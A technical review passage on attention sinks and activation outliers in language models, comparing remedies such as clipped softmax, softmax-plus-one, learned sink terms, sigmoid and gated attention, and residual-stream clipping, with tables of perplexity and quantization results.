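With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.025$, this gives 0.525 for a text of 20 tokens. For 128 tokens, the training length, it gives −2.175. Weights cannot be negative, so many must be clipped at that length. This can be a problem for a head that spreads its attention evenly. Over 128 tokens, each token gets a softmax weight of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.024, and the head outputs nothing. Over 20 tokens, each gets 0.05, and the same head adds a mixture of all 20 with a total weight of 0.525.

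Liao and Monz tried to fix this by recalculating $\gamma$ for each text length, so that the formula always gives the same total. In the 20-token example, $\gamma$ becomes −0.167 and the head outputs nothing again. The GLUE average rose to 73.8, almost eight points below the ordinary model's. Text length therefore explains part of the damage, but the cause of the rest has not been established.

### The failure in OPT

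Clipped softmax failed on the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta that predict the next token, like GPT-2. In Bondarenko and colleagues' main comparison, replacing the ordinary softmax with the clipped one raised perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29, kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728, and W8A8 perplexity from 21.18 to 37.20.

That comparison makes clipping look worse than it was. In the clipped runs, the group also applied weight decay to the learned scales of LayerNorm, which the baseline did not have. Their detailed results include a baseline with the same weight decay:

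| Softmax | Decay on LayerNorm scales | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
| Clipped, γ = −4/512 | Yes | 15.86 | 83.1 | 17,174 | 84.64 |
| Clipped, γ = −12/512 | Yes | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |

Compared with the matching baseline, the strongest clipping raised ordinary perplexity by 0.33 but barely changed W8A8 perplexity, so the weight decay seems responsible for the poor 8-bit result. Kurtosis did jump with clipping, but this may partly reflect how kurtosis works. When heads output zeros, most entries of the attention output are close to zero, so the remaining entries raise kurtosis even if they are no larger than before.

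Bondarenko's group had no explanation for the failure. Liao and Monz suggest that causal attention causes it. In BERT, every token in a sequence attends to the same number of tokens, whereas in OPT the first token attends only to itself and the last attends to all 512. Clipping nevertheless uses one $\gamma$ for every position. With $\gamma=-12/512$, evenly spread attention is clipped to zero only from the 44th token on, so a head cannot switch itself off at earlier positions by spreading its attention evenly.

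To test this, they let $\gamma$ depend on each token's position. Perplexity was 15.86 and W8A8 perplexity 18.33, both better than with ordinary clipping. But the new version also clipped much less. Its threshold is about a tenth of the average weight at each position, which at the end of a 512-token text is more than 100 times lower than before. The largest value was 241, closer to the 340 with an ordinary softmax than to the 63 with ordinary clipping. The weaker clipping may explain the improvement. In OPT with 350 million parameters, the new version's W8A8 result was significantly worse than with an ordinary softmax, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

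### Miller's argument for adding one

In the blog post *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller (2023) argued that clipping was the wrong way to fix a real problem. A softmax suits the end of the network, where the model has to choose among possible next tokens. An attention head instead adds information to an existing vector, and sometimes it has none to add. This should happen most often in specialised heads.

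Softmax-plus-one lets all the weights approach zero when all the scores are very negative, while keeping the ratios between them the same as in an ordinary softmax. It also always passes back some gradient, whereas clipped weights pass back none. Bondarenko and colleagues consider the missing gradient an advantage because it stops outliers from growing, but Miller objects that learning stalls where the weights are clipped.

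He also expected the normalisation after attention to make up for the smaller outputs. That is true in a post-norm model such as BERT, but a pre-norm model adds the attention output to the residual stream without normalising it first, so the attention output matrix would have to learn larger values instead.

Miller ran no experiments, but declared himself 99.44 per cent sure that the change would end the outlier problem.

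### What softmax-plus-one removes

Kaul and colleagues ran the experiment. Several of their models combine softmax-plus-one with the OrthoAdam optimiser, but the table includes only models trained with ordinary Adam, so the two models in each pair differ only in their softmax. The third column shows the share of all pairs of a head and an attending token in which the first token received the most attention.

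| Model | Softmax | First token ranks highest | Perplexity | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60M | Ordinary | 48.9% | 31.9 | 1,856 | 267 | 77.9 |
| GPT-2 style, 60M | Plus one | 2.1% | 31.6 | 305 | 259 | 81.4 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | Ordinary | 52.7% | 22.9 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | Plus one | 2.4% | 22.7 | 1,134 | 968 | 144.2 |
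| Llama style, 130M | Ordinary | 10.5% | 17.4 | 4,623 | 1,627 | 170.0 |
| Llama style, 130M | Plus one | 1.6% | 17.2 | 1,340 | 1,230 | 181.2 |

The sink at the first token almost disappeared, and perplexity improved slightly in all three models. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the first token's largest value fell from about seven times that of other tokens to about the same size. However, the outlier dimensions that all tokens share remained, and their kurtosis rose a little.

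Miller's prediction was right about sinks and about most of the excess at the first token, but wrong about outliers in general. Su and colleagues credit softmax-plus-one with reducing kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, but that model also used OrthoAdam. The good results with 4-bit weights also come from combining the two changes. At 1.4 billion parameters, perplexity after conversion was 13.6 with both changes and 3,578 with neither, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

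The results also weaken one step of the no-op argument. Bondarenko's group argued that outliers keep growing because softmax never outputs an exact zero. Softmax-plus-one never outputs an exact zero either, yet the values at the first token shrank by a factor of three to six. Having somewhere to put unwanted attention therefore seems to matter more than being able to output exact zeros.

### Learned keys and values

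A head can also learn its own sink. Su and colleagues trace the first explicit version to the researchers who gave massive activations their name in 2024. That team added a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ to each head:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compared three GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned token at the start of every text, and one had an extra learned key and value in each attention head. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this figure perplexity, but it must be the loss, because a GPT-2 model could not reach a perplexity that low. Only the model with the added keys and values had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with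 depth, and most of its attention went to the added keys, even in the first layer.

The learned start token probably failed because it passes through the network like any other token. To attract attention in layer 10, for example, it must reach that layer with a distinctive vector, which massive activations provide. The key $k'$ is part of the head, so it needs no activation.

The same team tried three simpler variants, and each still had massive activations:

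- softmax-plus-one, which amounts to setting both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero
- one additional learned entry in every query and key
- a learned constant added to the output of each head

The first of these is less at odds with Kaul and colleagues than it may seem, because their two models with 130 million parameters also kept values above 1,000 after the change. The third shows that a constant output is not enough, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a learned value alone leaves the sink in place, whereas a learned key with a value of zero replaces it.

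A learned key has one advantage over a constant in the denominator: its score is the dot product of $k'$ with the current token's query, so the head can raise it for tokens where it has nothing to add and lower it for others. The number $s$ in a learned sink term is the same for every token, and *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) argues that the term therefore cannot adapt to the context. That is only partly true, because the sink's share of attention also depends on the real tokens' scores. A head can still switch itself off, but only by lowering all of those scores together.

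Added keys do not always remove massive activations in larger models, as Owen and colleagues found with their one-billion-parameter Llama model.

### GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash

The learned sink term needs only one number per head and is the version used in large open models. Su and colleagues name two examples in their 2026 survey, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Other models, such as Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, use gates for the same purpose. The naming can be confusing because *Affine-Scaled Attention* and some other papers call the learned term itself an "attention sink".

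*Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on protecting models against hidden instructions in their input, describes how GPT-OSS implements the sink. The model appends the sink's learned score to the scores of the real tokens and applies an ordinary softmax to them all. It then discards the sink's weight without rescaling the others, and multiplies the remaining weights by the values. If the sink's weight is 0.9, the real tokens' weights add up to 0.1.

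The term may be particularly useful in GPT-OSS because half of its layers restrict attention to a window of recent tokens. In a long text, the first token lies outside that window, so heads in these layers cannot use it as a sink. The learned term is available at every position in every layer. *Affine-Scaled Attention* mentions reports that the term makes GPT-OSS training more stable.

Studies disagree on whether this change removes the sink at the first token. Qiu and colleagues found neither massive activations nor sinks at real tokens in GPT-OSS. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found both in the 20-billion-parameter version, with sinks mainly in the middle layers. The strength of the sinks rises and falls from layer to layer, which would fit the model's alternation between layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, which often excludes the first token,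 and layers that attend to the whole text.

The 2025 paper suggests that GPT-OSS keeps its sinks because its learned term has no value vector. On this view, some heads need to add a constant to their output, and they still use the first token because a term with a value of zero cannot supply one. However, the small models of Gu and colleagues had no learned value either, and they lost the sink at the first token. Those models had a key that responds to the query, while GPT-OSS has only a fixed number, so the missing key could equally be the reason. Training two versions of one model, with and without a learned value, would test which explanation is right. It would not settle the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues, which may come from different texts, thresholds or model sizes.

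### Sigmoid attention and Softpick

Sigmoid attention has no shared denominator. Each score $x$ becomes a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, regardless of the other scores. A score of −2 gives a weight of 0.119, so three tokens with that score receive 0.358 in total.

The billion-parameter sigmoid model of Gu and colleagues had almost no sinks and no massive activations. Its loss was slightly higher, equivalent to an increase of about 3 per cent in perplexity. A sigmoid head doesn't need a sink, because it can give every token a low weight. It can still form one by giving the first token a weight near 1 and all others a weight near 0, so Su and colleagues overstate the case when they write that independent weights make sinks impossible by construction.

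The drawback of sigmoid weights is that their total has no fixed upper limit. One hundred tokens with a score of −2 receive a total weight of 11.9, compared with 0.931 under softmax-plus-one. Early in training, when scores are close to zero, every token gets a weight of about 0.5, so the weights in a head that attends to 4,096 tokens add up to about 2,048. Any component that the value vectors share is then added to the residual stream at a size that depends on the length of the text, which can make training unstable. Subtracting the logarithm of the text length from every score would largely offset this. Another option is to limit how many tokens each head attends to. Su and colleagues describe a method called SWAT that combines sigmoid weights with a sliding window, and they report competitive results on long texts.

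Softpick keeps a denominator, but like clipped softmax it sets low weights to exactly zero and doesn't require the remaining weights to sum to one. According to Su and colleagues, a Softpick model with 340 million parameters had no sinks, and kurtosis fell from 33,510 to 340. A kurtosis of 340 still means that some dimensions stand out strongly.

### Fast kernels and finished models

Models compute attention with highly optimised programs called kernels. The fastest kernels read the keys and values in blocks and keep a running total of the softmax denominator, so they never store the full table of attention weights. Su and colleagues warn that a modified softmax may not work with such kernels. How serious this is depends on the modification.

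For softmax-plus-one and learned sink terms it is a minor problem. If $D$ is the ordinary denominator, $\sum_j e^{x_j}$, then

$$\text{output with sink term} = \frac{D}{D+e^{s}} \times \text{ordinary output}$$

The kernel already calculates $D$, so the change needs only one extra multiplication per head and token. In the example with three scores of −2, $D$ is 0.406. With $s=0$, the factor is 0.289, the same as the total in the first table.

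Clipped softmax is harder to implement in a kernel that computes attention in blocks. Whether a weight falls below the threshold depends on the final denominator, which isn't available until the kernel has read every key. The kernel would have to read the keys again or store all the scores. Sigmoid attention needs no denominator and is simple to compute in blocks, but it still requires its own kernel.

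None of these changes is easy to apply to a model that has already been trained. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the output of an ordinary softmax, so training leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary, and two heads that behave identically can have scores around 5 and around −5. Adding 1 to the denominator after training would hardly change the first head, but in a short text it would reduce the second head's output to almost nothing. Su and colleagues list the need to train from scratch as a limitation of both modified softmax functions and learned biases.

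## Gated attention

Gated attention keeps the standard softmax and multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model learns to compute from the current token. The gate can reduce a head's output to near zero, whereas a modified softmax can do so only when the head's attention scores are low. In models with up to 15 billion parameters, such gates have removed most attention sinks and massive activations, but their effect on perplexity has been less consistent.

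### A factor for each head and token

Let $y_t$ be a head's output at token $t$, which is a weighted sum of value vectors, and let $n_t$ be the normalised vector that enters the attention block. The gated output is

$$\tilde y_t = \sigma(W_g\, n_t)\odot y_t, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $W_g$ is an additional learned matrix. A per-dimension gate computes a separate factor for each entry of the head's output, and a per-head gate computes one factor for the whole head. A shared gate applies the same factors to every head.

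A learned sink term is also a kind of gate because it scales down the head's ordinary output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) writes the scaling factor as $\sigma(\log D - s)$, where $D$ is the softmax denominator and $s$ is a learned number. Apart from $s$, the factor depends only on the attention scores. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 5, 0 and 0. Softmax-plus-one, where $s$ is 0, passes 99 per cent of the ordinary output. An output gate has its own weights, so it can pass 2 per cent of the same output without changing the scores.

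The attention weights in a gated head still sum to one. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which includes per-head gates in its training recipe, notes that the gate doesn't change the softmax and only controls how strongly each head contributes. When a gate is almost closed, the head's attention pattern has little effect on the output, so training puts little pressure on the head to attend to a sink.

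A gate can also scale the values before the head mixes them. Its factor then depends on the token that supplies the value and is the same for every token that attends to it. For example, a head that links verbs to their direct objects has useful output at a verb but not at a comma. An output gate can open at the verb and close at the comma, but a gate on the object's value applies the same factor for both.

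### Early gates in BERT and OPT

Bondarenko and colleagues tested per-head gates in 2023, alongside clipped softmax. They computed each head's gating factor from only the slice of the input vector whose indices match the head's output, so the gates added about 780 parameters to each attention block of BERT-base. The table gives perplexity for their OPT models before and after 8-bit quantization (W8A8).

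| Model | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, W8A8 | Gated, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 15.84 | 15.50 | 21.18 | 16.25 |
| OPT-125M, weight decay on LayerNorm scales | 15.96 | 15.55 | 39.46 | 16.02 |
| OPT-350M | 13.19 | 13.01 | 37.52 | 14.42 |
| OPT-1.3B | 12.13 | 12.21 | 989.6 | 29.95 |

For the smallest model, the paper's main comparison, 15.84 with 15.55, mixes two weight-decay settings, but the gate helps by a similar amount in either one. Gates therefore worked in OPT, where clipped softmax had failed. But at 1.3 billion parameters, the gate slightly worsened ordinary perplexity and only partly solved the 8-bit problem, since 29.95 is still well over twice 12.21.

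The result also depended on how open the gates were at the start of training. In a six-layer BERT, gates that started almost fully open left the model with strong outliers, much like one without gates. Gates that started almost closed reduced the outliers but made predictions worse. Initial gate values between about 0.25 and 0.9 worked well.

### Gates in a 15-billion-parameter model

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. Most comparisons use a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active per token. Each variant trained on 400 billion tokens. They also enlarged the model in other ways to check whether a gate helps only because it adds parameters.

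| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201M | 5.953 |
| Four more experts | 400M | 5.964 |
| Gate on attention output, per dimension | 201M | 5.761 |
| Gate on attention output, per head | 1.6M | 5.792 |
| Gate on values, per dimension | 25M | 5.820 |
| Gate on queries, per dimension | 201M | 5.981 |
| Gate on keys, per dimension | 25M | 6.016 |
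| Gate after the heads are combined | 100M | 6.017 |

The per-dimension output gate lowers the loss by about 0.045, nearly four times as much as using the same number of parameters for extra query heads. The per-head gate gives almost nine tenths of that reduction with less than 1 per cent of the parameters. A gate on the combined output has almost no effect, because the heads' contributions have already been added together and it cannot switch off one head while leaving the others on.

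The gain varied more in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, where Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total size equal. The loss fell by 0.036 in a 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, but by only 0.008 in a 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion.

### Effects on sinks and massive activations

The same team measured how much attention goes to the first token in seven versions of the 15-billion-parameter model. They also recorded the largest activation in each layer and averaged these values over the layers. The first column of numbers shows the average gate value.

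| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Output, per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Values, per dimension | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

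The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate and that gate depends on the current token. The paper claims that shared gates and value gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but its own figures show that they reduce it by more than a third.

The value gate is the most informative case for how massive activations and attention sinks are linked. It shrinks the largest activations almost as much as an output gate does, yet the first token still receives 29.7 per cent of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations, which agrees with the normalisation experiments of Sun and colleagues. However, the largest activation under the value gate is still 125, which could dominate its vector if the other entries are small enough.

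The measurements do not support the explanation that activations are smaller because gated attention adds less to the residual stream. In the gated model, the average size of the entries in the attention output falls from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, close to the size in the model without gates. The two models therefore add similar amounts, one by closing gates and the other presumably by attending to a sink with a small value vector. Massive activations also come from feed-forward blocks, which these gates do not touch. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) nevertheless attributes a tenfold reduction in the largest activations to gate values that average 0.11. Its figures are so close to those in the table that they add little as an independent check.

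Gradients offer a better explanation. A per-head gate $g_t$ adds a factor to each term of the gradient that reaches the first token's value:

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t\,\nabla_{\tilde y_t} L$$

If 2,000 tokens attend to the same token, each with a weight of 0.05 and a gate of 0.1, that token's value receives 10 times the part that their gradients have in common. With a weight of 0.9 and no gate, it receives 1,800 times that part. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) likewise finds that the gate weakens gradients that pass through the values of sink tokens. If massive activations grow to dampen these gradients, as Chen and colleagues argue, a gated model has much smaller gradients to dampen.

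The same explanation applies to the value gate, which shrinks the gradient at the first token's value even when many tokens attend to that token. Chen and colleagues' V-scale is effectively a value gate, and it also shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

### Sinks as improvised gates

Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own 7-billion-parameter model and varied what the gate depends on. Some gates depended on the current token's vector, as in the formula above. Others were learned constants, or depended only on the token's position or original embedding.

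| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector | Dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector | Neither (one gate per token) | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a constant) | Dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (a constant) | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
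| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

They conclude that an attention sink is an implicit gate, which the model abandons once it has an explicit one. The arithmetic of attention supports this. Suppose that the sink token $s$ has a value of zero. The head's output is then

$$y_t = (1-a_{ts})\sum_{j\ne s} b_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad b_{tj} = \frac{a_{tj}}{1-a_{ts}}$$

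where the weights $b_{tj}$ sum to one. Putting 0.95 of the attention on the sink has the same effect as a gate of 0.05. The factor $1-a_{ts}$ differs between heads and depends on the current token's vector. An explicit gate replaces the sink only when it has both properties. A single gate for the whole token cannot close one head and open another, and a constant cannot respond to the text.

The constant gates also serve as a control, showing that an extra multiplication alone does not remove the sink. The gates that did remove the sink did not just move it to another early token, because Sun and colleagues count a head as having a sink if any of the first 32 positions in a 64-token text receives enough attention.

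Narrow heads and training only on late predictions also lower the sink ratio, but those settings were constant across the gating runs, so they cannot explain the differences in the table. The gating runs do not show why heads have to be switched off, because a gate would work for either of two possible reasons. A head may have no relevant information to add, or, as Barbero and colleagues argue, it may have to be switched off to avoid mixing tokens too much.

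A low sink ratio is also weak evidence that a gated model makes better use of its attention. If a head's gate is nearly closed, its attention can spread over ordinary tokens with almost no effect on the model's output.

### Sinks that a gate does not replace

A gate is a poor substitute for sinks that add something to the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks from broadcast sinks in vision transformers. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, while a broadcast sink has one of ordinary length and adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

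They found both kinds in the largest version of DINOv2. The no-op sinks, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length, were mostly in early and middle layers, and the broadcast sinks mostly in deeper ones. They confirmed the difference by intervening on the sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed the model's final patch vectors very little, while giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the final vectors.

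When Fesser and colleagues added gates, the no-op sinks disappeared but the broadcast sinks increased. A gate can scale down what a head reads, but it has no vector of its own to distribute. They therefore added a separate pathway that carries shared information without occupying a position in the sequence. This reduced the broadcast sinks that had appeared with gating. Of the variants they tested, gates and the pathway together gave the best results on predictions for individual image patches.

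This is the clearest drawback in the published results, but it comes from image models, in which every patch can attend to every other. In language models, the sink ratio of 4.5 per cent means there can be only a few strong sinks of either kind, at least in short texts.

### Where the lower perplexity comes from

Removing the attention sink and lowering perplexity are only loosely related. In the 15-billion-parameter model, a gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.900, nearly half the improvement from the full gate, even though the first token still received 45.1 per cent of the attention.

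Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so together they amount to a single linear map from each token's vector. With 128 dimensions per head, that map can pass on only 128 independent directions. A gate between the two matrices makes the map more flexible. Applying RMSNorm, which is also non-linear, to each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847, which supports this explanation. RMSNorm enlarges small outputs, which should make no-ops harder, so the improvement probably doesn't come from better no-ops.

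The constant gate lowered perplexity to 5.917. The paper attributes this to non-linearity too, but multiplying each dimension by a fixed number is linear, and the output matrix could absorb it. A constant gate can help only by changing how training proceeds. The difference could also be chance, since the paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, splits the benefit differently. Abstention is a head's ability to add nothing. Noise filtering is the ability to weaken a particular value because of its content, for example when it carries features that are irrelevant to the head. A value gate provides some of both. If $g_j$ is the gate on token $j$'s value, then

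$$\sum_j a_{tj}\,g_j\,v_j = Z_t \sum_j \frac{a_{tj}\,g_j}{Z_t}\,v_j, \qquad Z_t = \sum_j a_{tj}\,g_j$$

The sum on the right is a weighted average that gives more weight to values with open gates, and $Z_t$ scales the result down. For instance, if a head splits its attention equally between two values with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, $Z_t$ is 0.5 and the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

To separate the two benefits, Wang trained models with a learned sink term, which provides only abstention, and then added a value gate. Each figure is the average reduction in loss over three pairs of runs.

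| Model size | Sink term alone | Further gain from a value gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350M | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

Wang concludes that abstention accounts for most of the gain in the smallest models and filtering for about half of it in the largest. But the 0.0103 has a standard error of 0.0084, so the split at 350 million parameters is uncertain. The experiments also omit an output gate, which can weaken a head's whole mixture but not one token's value alone.

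If abstention lowers loss by only about 0.01 in larger models too, it explains a small part of the 0.040 reduction from the per-head gate at 15 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues found little or no gain from gating. Their best gate lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0, which, allowing for rounding, is a reduction in loss of at most 0.02. Their results confirm that gates remove sinks and massive activations, but not that gates improve predictions as much as Qiu and colleagues reported. The two teams used different data, architectures and amounts of training, any of which could explain the difference.

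### High learning rates and long texts

Gates also make training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters at a peak learning rate of 0.004, and measured a perplexity of 7.421 without gates and 7.288 with them. At twice that rate, perplexity rose to 9.195 without gates but only to 7.325 with them. In a longer run with larger batches, the ordinary model diverged at the higher rate while the gated one trained normally.

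They suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. But when they tried a simpler remedy, clipping every block's output at 300 or even at 100, the model still failed to converge at the higher learning rate. This casts some doubt on their explanation and means that large values in the residual stream are not the only source of the instability.

The effect on long texts is large but specific. The team prepared two models for texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with YaRN, which rescales the position information in queries and keys. RULER is a set of long-text tasks scored out of 100.

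| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the context extension, the two models perform almost equally, so sinks did little harm at the lengths used in training. The gap appears when YaRN changes the position information. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that an ordinary model's sinks depend on attention scores that this change disrupts, whereas a gate does not use position information directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that neither the architecture nor the length in these tests matches what companies now deploy.

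### Costs and adoption

Gating increases running time by less than 2 per cent, according to Qiu and colleagues. The per-dimension gate adds 201 million parameters, which is a little over 1 per cent of their 15-billion-parameter model but about 8 per cent of the parameters active for each token. The per-head gate adds 1.6 million, a negligible share of either total.

The larger drawback is having to train a new model. A gate is easier to add to a finished model than a modified softmax, because the gate can start at a value that changes nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues added gating to a pretrained OPT-1.3B, doubled each gate's output so that it began at about 1, and fine-tuned for 4,000 steps. The largest value was 50.9, compared with 79.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and kurtosis was 665 instead of 2,086. They also penalised large feed-forward outputs, which may account for part of the reduction.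 A kurtosis of 665 still indicates strong outliers. Su and colleagues list efficient ways to adapt pretrained models among the open problems, along with standard benchmarks for comparing remedies.

Wang notes that production models now use the output gate. Two examples are Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, both from Alibaba, whose Qwen team led the 2025 study. Qwen3-Next still has outlier dimensions, which a gate on attention does not remove.

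## Limiting the residual stream directly

Several methods limit the residual stream itself instead of changing attention. They cap its values, penalise large ones, replace the normalisation that follows, or fix the length of every vector. How much such a limit harms performance depends on whether the outliers served a function in the model.

### How an outlier turns the other dimensions down

Because of RMSNorm, shrinking a token's whole vector doesn't weaken the input to the next block, but enlarging a single entry weakens all the others. Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that outlier dimensions serve to weaken the other entries in this way, and call the effect outlier-driven rescaling. They see attention sinks as having the same effect in softmax, where a high score at one token lowers the weights of all the others.

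Their appendix gives a bound for a vector $x$ with one outlier. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the vector, $g_{\max}$ the largest learned RMSNorm weight, and $\epsilon$ the outlier's own weight as a fraction of $g_{\max}$. Then

$$\text{RMS}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(x)\big) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

The first term under the root is the share of squared length in the ordinary dimensions. The second is the outlier's share after scaling by its weight. With $g_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.004$, as for dimension 304 earlier, the limit falls from 0.71 when the outlier has half the squared length to 0.10 when it has 99 per cent. If $\epsilon$ were 1, the limit would be 1 regardless of the outlier's size, so the rescaling requires both a large entry and a small weight.

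An outlier of constant size preserves information about how large the other entries are, which RMSNorm would otherwise erase. In the earlier four-dimensional example, (100, 1, −1, 2) normalises to about (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.04). Doubling the last three entries gives about (2.00, 0.04, −0.04, 0.08), so the block receives those entries at about twice the size. Without the outlier, (0, 1, −1, 2) and (0, 2, −2, 4) normalise to the same vector. An outlier that took the same share of every vector, by contrast, would be pointless, because the learned weights could apply a fixed factor without it.

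The mathematics shows that a model can use outliers in this way, but not that it needs to. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why rescaling helps training.

### Clipping the stream

To test this need, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, with equal parameter counts across variants. They report one result per setting. The table shows the largest activation and the final loss with ordinary and gated attention.

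| Change | Largest activation | Loss | Largest activation, gated | Loss, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Values clipped at 100 | – | Diverged | – | – |
| Values clipped at 10 | – | Diverged | 10 | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward block | 1,300 | 1.975 | 800 | 1.955 |
| DynamicTanh for RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | 32 | 2.041 |

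With ordinary attention, clipping the residual stream at 1,000 caused frequent spikes in the loss curve and raised the loss by 0.006, about a tenth of the improvement Sun and colleagues (2026) got from doubling their training data. Clipping at 100 or below made training diverge early. With gated attention, the model trained even with clipping at 10, which raised the loss by 0.003.

Qiu and colleagues infer that most of the instability comes from disturbing attention. This fits the evidence that ordinary models use massive activations to form attention sinks, which a gated model hardly needs. The remaining 0.003 would be the harm from constraining outlier dimensions, but a difference that small between single runs could be chance.

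In their runs with linear attention, which doesn't normalise the attention weights, the largest activation fell to 510 and massive activations disappeared, but outlier dimensions remained. The loss was 1.933, lower than with softmax attention.

Clipping is an imprecise test of the rescaling argument because it limits an entry's absolute size, whereas rescaling depends on the entry's share of the vector. In a vector with 2,048 dimensions, an entry of 10 still accounts for 83 per cent of the squared length if every other entry is 0.1. Clipping also normally blocks the gradient at every entry above the cap, which can hurt training by itself. All the clipped runs used the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, so a lower rate might have prevented the divergence.

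Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward layers is a milder version of the same experiment, because a sigmoid never exceeds 1 and so makes extreme outputs harder to produce. The change worsened the result by 0.011 with ordinary attention and did not worsen it with gated attention. Qiu and colleagues suggest that SiLU's usual advantage comes largely from its ability to create outliers, and disappears once the model has an explicit way to rescale.

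### What DynamicTanh costs

DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately, has the form

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + \beta_i$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are learned. This makes rescaling by outliers impossible. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, an increase of 0.252. (The paper prints 0.259, which is the difference from the gated baseline.) In perplexity, that is a rise of about 29 per cent.

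Sun and colleagues found no such cost in their 7-billion-parameter model. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 billion | 100 billion as stated, 10 billion by the listed steps |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Change in loss with DynamicTanh | +0.252 | About −0.01 |

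The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues tried four rates for DynamicTanh, and without gates the model converged only at the lowest, 0.0005. The other team trained everything at 0.0003, where DynamicTanh should be stable. A higher rate helped their RMSNorm model little, since doubling it lowered perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0.

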